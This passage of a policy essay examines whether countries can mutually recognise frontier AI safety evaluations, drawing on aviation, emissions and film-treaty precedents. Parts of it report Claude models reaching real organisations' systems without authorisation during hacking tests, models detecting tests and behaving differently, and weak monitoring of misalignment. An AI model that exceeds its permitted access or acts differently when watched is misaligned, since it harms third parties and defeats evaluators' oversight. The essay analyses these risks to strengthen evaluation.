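Authorities also decided separately when to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. EASA waited until January 2021, after it had reviewed the flight controls well beyond MCAS and its own pilots had tested the modified aircraft. Canada also did its own review. EASA and Canada both let pilots cut the power to a false stall warning, which could distract a crew already dealing with a bad sensor. The FAA had not included this step. China did not approve the changes until December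 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

Some of China's delay may have been due more to its trade dispute with Washington than to engineering. Outsiders can't easily tell a cautious regulator from one under political pressure. A right to stop protects both, and Boeing had little recourse in either case.

The agreement survived the two crashes, though they made EASA less willing to accept the FAA's judgement. EASA still relies on the FAA for much of the work on American aircraft, but it announced that it would look more closely at Boeing's designs and at safety-critical systems it would once have left to the FAA.

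### Conditions for relying on foreign tests

Each of these systems has a common test method, some check on the evaluators, a narrow scope and a right to stop accepting another country's results. Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others.

Countries can share a test method even if their laws differ. Germany and the United States can use the same rat study while disagreeing about how much risk to farm workers is acceptable, and in 1998 European and American laboratories each learned to apply the other side's rules. But the method must make it unlikely that two competent evaluators will reach different results. The Common Criteria members had a detailed international standard, but they cut back recognition because they did not think the standard made results comparable enough.

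Checking the evaluators has been the weakest part of these arrangements. Other countries evaluated India's inspection programme, and the FAA was probably the most respected aviation authority in the world. In both cases, the foreign regulator had good reasons to trust the body it dealt with but knew much less about the organisation that produced the evidence. Someone therefore has to examine individual pieces of work, as the EPA's reviewer did, in addition to periodic reviews of the national authority. That requires access to more than the conclusions.

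Governments made faster progress when they kept the scope narrow. The OECD lets a country take part for industrial chemicals without covering pesticides, and the FDA could recognise French inspectors while it was still assessing Slovak ones. The 1998 agreement combined six sectors in one package and gave regulators a fixed time to build trust in each other, which some of them had not asked to do.

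All the arrangements let a country protect itself when it loses confidence in foreign work, but this is easier under some than others. A regulator that finds fraud in one laboratory must trace every product that relied on its data, whereas an aviation authority can ground a whole model in a day. Countries also need expertise to protect themselves well. EASA and Canada could impose their own conditions on the 737 MAX because they had engineers and test pilots who understood it. A country with neither could ground the aircraft, but would have to wait for someone else to determine when it was safe to fly.

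## Whether a model evaluation can be relied on in a second country

Suppose a regulator in Canberra receives a British report on a new American model and has to decide whether Australia still needs its own test. The regulator would have to find out how the British evaluators obtained the model, whether Australians will use the same one, how rigorously they tested it, and what has changed since. Most of these facts are harder to establish for a frontier model than for a weedkiller.

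### Access before release

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico in attributing the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed official said the government wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" while it worked with the government to reach more partners at home and abroad.

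METR, an American non-profit that assesses frontier models, had tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) could use the model for ten business days and read its reasoning, but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. In September, a foreign government looking for an independent view of Mythos 5.1 could have read METR's summary, but UK AISI had no findings to offer.

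The American concern had some merit. Whoever first has a model that can find unknown flaws in software has a chance to repair those flaws or exploit them. But UK AISI is an ally's testing body, and if evaluators get only ten business days with a model, a delay of two or three weeks is enough to push a test past the release date.

On 11 October, less than three weeks after Politico revealed the request, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped it. The Straits Times saw this as part of a softer American line on AI safety. Two days earlier, President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately explained the change, so it is hard to know how firm it is.

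Washington had also restricted access earlier in 2026, when it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Stan notes, citing Bloomberg. The government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 30 June, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) still described the administration as keeping the most powerful models from its allies. A country that planned to rely on British tests would have had none during such a period. The European film convention guarantees every co-producer access to the master, but no agreement gives UK AISI a right to see a model.

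American government tests would be a poor substitute because their benchmarks are classified. The administration also does not plan to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models and will give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Open-weight models avoid the problem of access because their developers publish the weights. An institute in Nairobi or Seoul can download a model and test it without permission. It can also check a British result by repeating the test on exactly the same file. UK AISI tests open-weight models on some of the simulated networks it uses for closed ones. In its 2025 tests of hacking ability, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. Open weights therefore help least with the newest abilities, which governments worry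 about most. They also help only after release, when the model can no longer be recalled.

### Whether the tested model is the released one

A developer usually keeps working on a model after giving evaluators a copy. It may train the model further, compress it to make it cheaper to run, or add filters that block dangerous requests. A dishonest developer could also give evaluators a weaker version. The second country therefore needs to know whether the model on sale is the one that was evaluated and, if not, how the two differ.

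For open-weight models, it is easy to check whether the released model is the one that was evaluated. The evaluators compute a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from the file of weights, and print it in their report. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash. Anyone who downloads the model can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the report.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so a regulator sees only the model's answers. The regulator could run some of the original test questions on the public product and compare the results, but the product's filters would change many of the answers even if the weights were identical.

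One possible solution is secure hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that run only code both sides have approved. Nvidia already offers a version of this on its AI chips. The evaluators would test the model inside such an environment, and the hardware would produce a signed record of the code and weights it had run. When the developer offered the model to the public, its servers would produce the same kind of record, and the regulator could check that the two matched. The evaluators could do their tests without receiving the developer's weights or revealing their questions.

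Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. They had in mind an agreement between countries like the United States and China, in which a state might cheat on behalf of its own developers. Britain and Australia would mostly be checking a private company that could face penalties and lose customers if caught switching models, so less secure hardware might be good enough.

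Coverage is a harder problem because a developer runs a popular model on many chips at once, and a record from one server proves nothing about the others. The developer could also run the approved model for most customers and a different one for a few. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers can make up for some of the gaps in the technology. An engineer who knows that the company swapped the model may expose the swap more reliably than a chip's records would.

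Two years later, much of this still needs research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and finds that they vary in maturity. For now, a second country would mostly have to trust the developer's claim about which model it is selling.

### Why two teams get different scores

Even when two teams test the same model, their scores depend partly on how many tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, they let it use. UK AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", and plots how far each model gets against the number of tokens it uses. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. An institute that stopped each attempt at 10 million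 tokens could get a lower average for the same model than one that allowed 100 million.

The number of attempts also varies. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It gave some older models 15 attempts of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, so their averages at the full budget are less certain.

Chance matters a lot with so few attempts. If two institutes each give ten attempts to a model that succeeds exactly half the time, their totals will differ by three or more about one time in four, even if they test it in the same way. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. If an Australian team had got six out of ten, the difference alone would not have shown that either team had made a mistake.

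A test can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit to the model's abilities, but said it would need more hard tasks to establish one. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. A foreign government that accepted METR's view would be accepting this judgement as well as the test scores.

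### Joint evaluations since 2024

Joint evaluations are the obvious way to find out how far two countries' methods differ. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to align their approaches, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Later that year they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. Each country's institute ran its own tests, and their joint reports set out the results side by side.

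Those models are now far behind the frontier, and no government's approval depended on the results. The US has continued its side of the arrangement without an equivalent role for Britain. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are still running, on updated terms. UK AISI must make its own arrangements with the companies, and the dispute in September showed that Washington can easily disrupt them.

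Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and to work on compatible standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices. They are also "exploring" coordinated evaluations. The partnership does not oblige either country to accept the other's test results.

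A larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has more experience of testing together. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members held three joint exercises in its first year. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who took part |
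|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model | Academic knowledge, invented answers, ability in several languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore led |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards | Singapore led; every other member except the United States took part |
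| July 2025 | Open and closed models working as agents | Data leaks and fraud; hacking | Singapore led on leaks and fraud, Britain on hacking; again without the United States |

The second exercise is the most useful for mutual recognition. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, so a British test in English could miss a weakness that matters in Kenya, where many people would use the model in Kiswahili. The institutes scored answers both with an AI judge and by hand, and the scores sometimes differed. A country receiving a score would therefore want to know whether a person or an AI had marked the answers.

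But the exercises provide little evidence of how closely two institutes would agree on the same model. In the second one, countries mostly handled their own languages, so a difference between the French and Japanese results could come from the language or from the testers. In the third, the members focused more on problems with the tests than on the results. Australia's AI Safety Institute says joint testing is meant to improve the ability to measure capabilities and risks accurately. To measure disagreement between testers, several institutes would have to test one model independently, in one language and with the same written instructions, and compare their scores.

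### Shared guidance and its open questions

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, mainly for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, improve elicitation over repeated attempts, keep logs and find faults in a test. Good logs would be particularly useful to a second country. If a model failed because a tool in the test crashed, a log would show the crash, but the final score would look the same as a real failure.

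The guidance is voluntary, and members published separate papers on questions it left open. Singapore's institute addressed how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. A bank's chatbot, for example, may combine a model with customer records, a search tool and the bank's own filters. Singapore recommends using realistic test environments, combining automatic, AI and human scoring, and considering how a system reached its result. A test of the model alone may be of little use to a second country if local companies sell the model only as part of a larger system.

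The French institute advises evaluators with limited time and money to ask which result would change the decision they are informing. This is sensible for a national body but makes recognition harder, because the second country may have a different decision to make. Suppose British evaluators wanted to know whether a model could help an expert attack a power station, and stopped as soon as they found that it could. An Australian regulator who wanted to know whether the model could help an amateur couldn't learn that from their report, even though the British had done good work.

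Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons or ways to get around a model's safeguards. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of the training data for future models, which could otherwise learn the answers.

The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents. Agents are harder to evaluate because they act over hours or days in an environment that evaluators have to build, and small differences in that environment can change the result.

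### The conditions behind a score

UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The test simulates a company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

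A regulator in another country who saw only "12 out of 12" could easily draw the wrong conclusion. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. No security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake had given the models more initial access than the evaluators intended.

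Readers need to know what the extra access was to judge how much that mistake matters. Starting with a password that a real attacker would have to steal may let a model skip the hardest step, while seeing part of the network that it would have found in ten minutes anyway hardly matters. The result still has some value, and UK AISI still considers it evidence for OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' hacking ability. But a country that wanted to know whether the model could get into a hospital network from outside would need another test, or at least an estimate of how much the extra access had helped.

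The number of runs is another condition to report, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect record over 12 attempts. A foreign reader also can't tell from UK AISI's phrase "every completed run" whether any other runs ended early, or why.

The security company Irregular tested one of the same models and got very different numbers. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the most difficult ones.

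| Test | Evaluator | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | UK AISI | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | Irregular | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | Irregular | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | Irregular | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | Irregular | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | 27% | 59% |

The two evaluators' findings are compatible because their tests set different tasks. FrontierCyber requires a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, while Zero Energy requires it to find a way through one simulated network. The difficulty labels don't help much either, since the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. A country that received only the British report might think almost nothing could stop GPT-6 Astra, while one that received only Irregular's might think the model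 fails more often than it succeeds.

They do agree that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. A second country can probably rely on this kind of comparison more than on any single score, because many peculiarities of a test affect both models. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start on Zero Energy, the setup error cannot explain why that model never got in.

Evaluators can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An evaluator writing a report straight after one of these tests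 would have described it in good faith as a closed simulation.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. To correct the record, a foreign authority would have needed the transcripts, not just a written assessment, and probably an AI system to help read them.

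Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

### What the published report leaves out

Companies and governments often withhold part of an evaluation, and the withheld part can change the conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher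 risk.

METR had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, and some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator in Seoul or Brussels who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a view of Anthropic's safeguards. Outsiders learned of this problem from METR's review, but they still could not see the examples.

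Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report and did not investigate the company themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

METR got much deeper access for a second project, which it published in November. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

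A second country cannot easily judge an evaluation when much of the evidence is private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A foreign authority deciding whether to side with METR or Anthropic on the threshold would lack much of the evidence behind the disagreement. It could rely on METR's reputation or ask for the private material, which would require the company's agreement.

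Anthropic's reason for secrecy may be genuine, because evidence of how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer could be valuable to its competitors. But a company can give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. METR disclosed the redactions, so outsiders at least know how much is missing.

Whether an evaluation can be relied on also depends on who controls its text. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.1, although METR approved the final version. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, access and terms. The Mythos 5.1 summary seems to fall short on editorial control, but METR disclosed the arrangement,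 so a foreign reader can take that into account.

Governments can share secret findings privately. Britain and Canada plan to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. That could help Australia when its law comes into force. It does not help the EU or South Korea, which are outside the partnership and already have rules that a foreign evaluation could help to satisfy. The EU's AI Office might receive only the public version of a British report that Canadian officials had read in full.

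### How quickly a result goes out of date

A firewall's certification applies to the version its evaluators examined. A frontier model can change more often than a firewall, sometimes under the same name. UK AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier version completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six of ten. That difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. A country that had accepted the first result would have had outdated information about the model, even though its name had not changed.

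A model's abilities can grow even if the model itself doesn't change. A developer might add a web browser, let the model run its own code or allow it to work for days instead of hours. Customers can do some of this too, and researchers keep finding better prompts. Suppose British evaluators tested a model without internet access in March and found that it could not plan an attack on a real company. If the developer connected it to the internet in May, the March report would still describe the test correctly, but it would be of little use to an Australian regulator.

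Safeguards can change even faster. A developer may loosen a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions, or offer trusted customers a version without it. If someone publishes a new way to get round the safeguards, a finding that they work can become false overnight, even if the developer has changed nothing. The problem is worse for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

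How long a second country can rely on an evaluation depends on what the evaluation found. If British evaluators show that a model can break into a well-protected network, that will remain true of that version, and later tools and prompts will probably make it better at hacking. If the model fails, they have shown only that they could not get it to succeed with the methods and budget they had. Australia could reasonably use an old British finding of danger to restrict a model, but it would need more recent evidence to treat the model as safe.

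Tests become outdated too. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". By December, UK AISI had built several harder networks, and two models had completed the hardest. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer shows which model is more dangerous, so an institute has to keep replacing its tests. Two countries that want comparable results would have to replace their tests at the same time, or one would be using a test that the other had already abandoned.

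Reviews also take time. In November, METR published an assessment of the models Anthropic had in mid-July, almost four months earlier. By then, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

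## Where the comparison with film fails

A film has no national status under the treaty between Britain and India until officials in both countries approve it, but a frontier model has its abilities before anyone tests it, and an evaluation can get them wrong. This is probably the most basic reason a film treaty is an imperfect template for a treaty on AI evaluations.

### Status and fact

A co-production counts as a national film in both countries because their film authorities approved it, so nobody can show by studying the film more closely that it was never national. Safety evaluators make a factual claim about a model, and that claim can be wrong. If they report that a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and it can, the report is false no matter how many governments accept it.

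Film authorities rely on some facts that producers can lie about, such as how much money each producer put in. But in the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published, a film provides the necessary benefits only if each authority "is satisfied" that it does, so the authorities' opinion is part of the test. If the authorities later discover a lie, they can withdraw the approval, and the producers may have to repay their tax credits, which undoes most of the damage. A government can also withdraw its acceptance of an AI evaluation, but by then a criminal may already have used the model.

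The two kinds of decision also differ when authorities disagree. A film might benefit Indian culture and do nothing for British culture, so the Indian ministry could approve it and the British department reject it, and both could be right. But if two teams test the same model under the same conditions and disagree about whether it can break into a hospital's network, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement is a reason to investigate.

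Supporters of a treaty can reasonably reply that meeting a legal requirement is also a status. A driver whose car passes its annual inspection has met the legal requirement, even if the brakes fail the next day. A treaty could similarly count a test by UK AISI as the outside evaluation that the EU's code of practice calls for, without declaring the model safe.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests how to keep such a status narrow. It argues that findings from licensed private bodies that would check AI systems should apply only to the uses, conditions and limitations they record, and should not be extended to a developer, a family of models or a brand. If a treaty followed this advice, a developer could not use an evaluation of its spring model to meet the requirement for its autumn one.

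This answers the legal objection but not the practical one. National status itself gives film producers the access to money and markets they want, whereas governments require AI safety evaluations to find dangers. If British evaluators missed a danger and Australia accepted their report, the developer would have met the Australian requirement, but Australians would still be exposed to the danger.

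The status could also mislead people. A hospital manager who heard that two governments recognised an evaluation might assume that both had tested the model, when only one had. A similar assumption about a co-production would be correct, because both governments examine the film.

### What a second test is worth

When film authorities approve a sham co-production, most of the cost falls on taxpayers in the countries that approved it. Recognition of AI evaluations removes a check, and a mistake may harm people in other countries. If British evaluators underrated a model's hacking ability and Australia relied on their report, the first victim could be a bank in Manila, although the Philippines had no part in the treaty.

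How much protection a country loses by dropping its own test depends on how often the two tests would have missed the same danger. Suppose each evaluation misses a danger with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is r. If r is 0, one team's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's. If r is 1, both teams always miss the same dangers. The probability that both miss a danger is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

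Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a more general version of this formula for AI systems that audit other AI systems and point out that "a perfectly correlated auditor adds nothing".

If two evaluations each miss 20% of dangers and their errors are independent, both miss a given danger 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). With perfect correlation, the figure is 20%, the same as for a single evaluation.

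A second test also adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each evaluation wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, the errors have the same correlation, and one alarm is enough to delay a release.

| Tests | Dangerous models missed, per 100 | Harmless models flagged, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 10 |
| Two, r = 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 12 | 14.5 |
| Two, r = 1 | 20 | 10 |

If 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous and the correlation were 0.5, the second test would catch 8 more dangerous models and delay about 40 more harmless ones, or roughly five false alarms for each extra dangerous model found. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, there would be about 56 false alarms for each extra dangerous model found. That ratio might still be acceptable if the danger is a biological weapon and a false alarm delays a developer by two weeks, but not if the danger is that a chatbot sometimes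 gives bad legal advice.

Nobody seems to have measured how closely the errors of two AI safety institutes are correlated, but evidence from software engineering suggests that the correlation is well above zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Later theorists explained such results by noting that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle, and some dangers in AI models are probably hard for every institute to detect.

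*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine AI models, from seven model families, in judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, and the nine models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. If two safety evaluations each missed 20% of dangers and their errors had the same correlation, about 10% of dangers would be missed by both.

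Judging sentences is very different from testing whether a model can hack a network, so 0.39 is only a rough guide. But institutes already use AI to score some answers, which may give them the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, two institutes that use the best available AI judges could miss more of the same dangers, even if each judge makes fewer mistakes.

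A model that can detect tests could mislead both teams at once. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) warns that evaluation becomes "safety theatre" if regulators see only how a model behaves in tests while its developer also sees how it behaves in use.

Carmakers have already exploited this weakness. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019) describes software that Volkswagen admitted installing in 11 million diesel cars. The software switched on the full emissions controls when it detected a laboratory test and switched them off on the road. A second laboratory running the same test would have got the same false result. Road tests were more useful, and in 2011 the European Commission's research centre had reported that cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. The scandal broke only in 2015, when the American EPA accused Volkswagen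 of violating US standards.

Two countries could instead pool their budgets for one joint evaluation, with longer test runs and better elicitation. If each separate evaluation misses a share p of dangers and their errors have a correlation of r, the joint evaluation finds more dangers when its own miss rate is below p² + r × p(1 − p). Suppose the extra money cuts the miss rate from 20% to 10%. Two separate evaluations would together miss 4% of dangers if their errors were unrelated, and 12% if the correlation were 0.5. The joint evaluation finds more dangers when the correlation is above 0.375, which is just under Kohli's figure. If the money cut the miss rate only to 15%, the correlation would have to be above about 0.69.

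A joint evaluation may also raise fewer false alarms because it produces only one verdict. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that teams which share test infrastructure can reuse evidence that its safety controls work and check only what differs in their own evaluation. This could make later evaluations cheaper. But a mistake in the shared infrastructure affects everyone's results. If two governments had jointly run the UK AISI test in which OpenAI's models got too much initial access, neither would have had an unaffected result for comparison.

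Plain recognition does worst in this calculation, unless the errors are perfectly correlated. The second country drops its test, the first country's test doesn't improve, and the miss rate stays at 20%. The best defence of recognition is that many countries have no test to drop. A government without a testing institute would gain a check by requiring developers to submit a British evaluation. A country with an institute could use the time it saves to test for something the British didn't, although the formula doesn't guarantee that it would.

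### Choosing the most lenient evaluator

Britain's tax-relief boom showed that financial incentives influence where producers make films, but a film treaty gives them little chance to seek out lenient officials because both countries' authorities have to approve the film. A lenient British department cannot approve it on India's behalf. If an AI treaty had every member accept every other member's evaluations, a developer would need only one favourable report and might be able to choose who wrote it.

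Suppose the treaty has three evaluators of different strictness.

| Evaluator | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 20% |
| Moderate | 20% | 10% |
| Lenient | 40% | 2% |

If governments assigned models to these evaluators at random, about 23 of every 100 dangerous models would pass. If every developer chose the lenient one, 40 would pass. The country with the strict evaluator would then miss four times as many dangerous models as before, although its own evaluator had not become worse. Even a developer that sincerely believed its model was harmless would prefer the lenient evaluator, because the risk of a false alarm there is 2% rather than 20%.

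The result is worse still if a developer can try all three evaluators and submit only the most favourable report. If the evaluators' errors are unrelated, all three would catch a dangerous model about 43% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6), so 57 of every 100 would pass. If the strict evaluators also caught everything that the lenient one caught, only 40 would pass. Unrelated errors therefore let more dangerous models through when a developer needs just one pass, but they are useful if the governments see all three reports and act on any alarm, because fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous models would then get through.

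Europe's system for approving cars had this weakness. The European Commission's *Additional analysis to complement the impact assessment* (2016) explains that any of 28 national authorities could approve a car for sale throughout the EU, and that the testing services were not equally strict. The European Parliament's committee report *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that countries interpreted the rules differently and that some authorities had much more expertise and money than others. It also criticised governments for ignoring possible conflicts of interest when carmakers hired the testers. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, called the result a "race to the bottom" between authorities that wanted to keep carmakers' business.

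The evidence that carmakers sought out lenient authorities is less clear. In EUobserver's *MEPs wary of emissions 'shopping' by car makers*, some members of the European Parliament said new data showed manufacturers "shopping around". But the same investigation found that Luxembourg and Malta approved far fewer cars than the Commission had assumed. Germany's own authority had approved some of the Volkswagens that it later recalled. A regulator's leniency toward a major domestic company may be as dangerous as a small country's desire to attract business. A treaty that let American evaluators approve American AI models for all member countries would carry a similar risk.

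Recognition systems commonly let applicants choose their evaluator. According to the law firm CMS, a maker of medical devices can use any designated certification body in any EU country, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. This lets manufacturers avoid a body that is slow or lacks the right expertise. AI developers could also have good reasons to choose, for example if only one evaluator had experts on biological weapons.

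Private evaluators would depend more on developers for income than government institutes do. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems meet goals set by the state. If other governments accepted these organisations' findings, the organisations could have the world's largest AI companies as clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor may believe its future work depends on favourable findings. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same company, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers.

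Auditors also have very few potential clients. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. An auditor that worked equally for all five, and for nobody else, would get 20% of its revenue from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that this small market makes it hard for an auditor to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of its revenue.

A treaty need not let developers choose their evaluators. Governments could assign evaluators, or require developers to disclose every evaluation, including unfavourable ones. Public funding would also help, although a government institute still has some reason to avoid offending a developer if it needs that developer's permission to test the next model.

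The EU kept its system of mutual recognition for cars after the scandal but put it under closer supervision. The European Court of Auditors reports that the Commission can now review national authorities' work, test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties. According to *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*, other countries can challenge the appointment of a testing service. Manufacturers still pay the testers directly, although the Commission proposed ending this. The EU can supervise national authorities because its members have given it that power, but Britain, Australia and South Korea have no common authority that could supervise AI evaluators.

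### Unequal AI industries

Britain and India signed a film treaty partly because their industries had "shared or complementary characteristics", according to the treaty's preamble. Each country had studios, skilled workers and places to film. The two governments also promised to keep a general balance between the work that benefits each country. The Screen Australia text of Australia's agreement with India also requires an overall balance. Such promises make sense only if both countries make films.

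Frontier AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies because training frontier models takes so much money and computing power. If Britain and Australia recognised each other's evaluations, most of the models would come from companies in a third country, as if Belgium and Portugal had signed a co-production treaty for films made in Hollywood.

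Smaller countries have a weaker bargaining position in AI than in film. If a film authority refuses a co-production, the foreign producers lose the benefits of national status in that country. A government that refuses a frontier model may hurt its own hospitals and businesses more than the developer. Constantin reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, argued that a country with rules but no companies to apply them to is no better off than one with companies but no rules. According to Business Quarter, British organisations increasingly buy AI from abroad through subscriptions and cloud services, so rules on foreign suppliers could affect many industries.

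In that remark, Reynolds overlooks that governments often regulate imports. Britain can set safety rules for aircraft it doesn't make. But unequal industries do affect who gains from recognition. American developers would avoid repeated tests, while the second country would give up a check without comparable relief for its own companies. It would need another benefit, such as earlier access to models, better evidence or savings for its institute.

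The strongest reply is that countries would exchange tests rather than models, and more countries have evaluators than have frontier developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten members did in the international network's three joint exercises. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests, or variations on them, in the exercise on AI agents. Kenya built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

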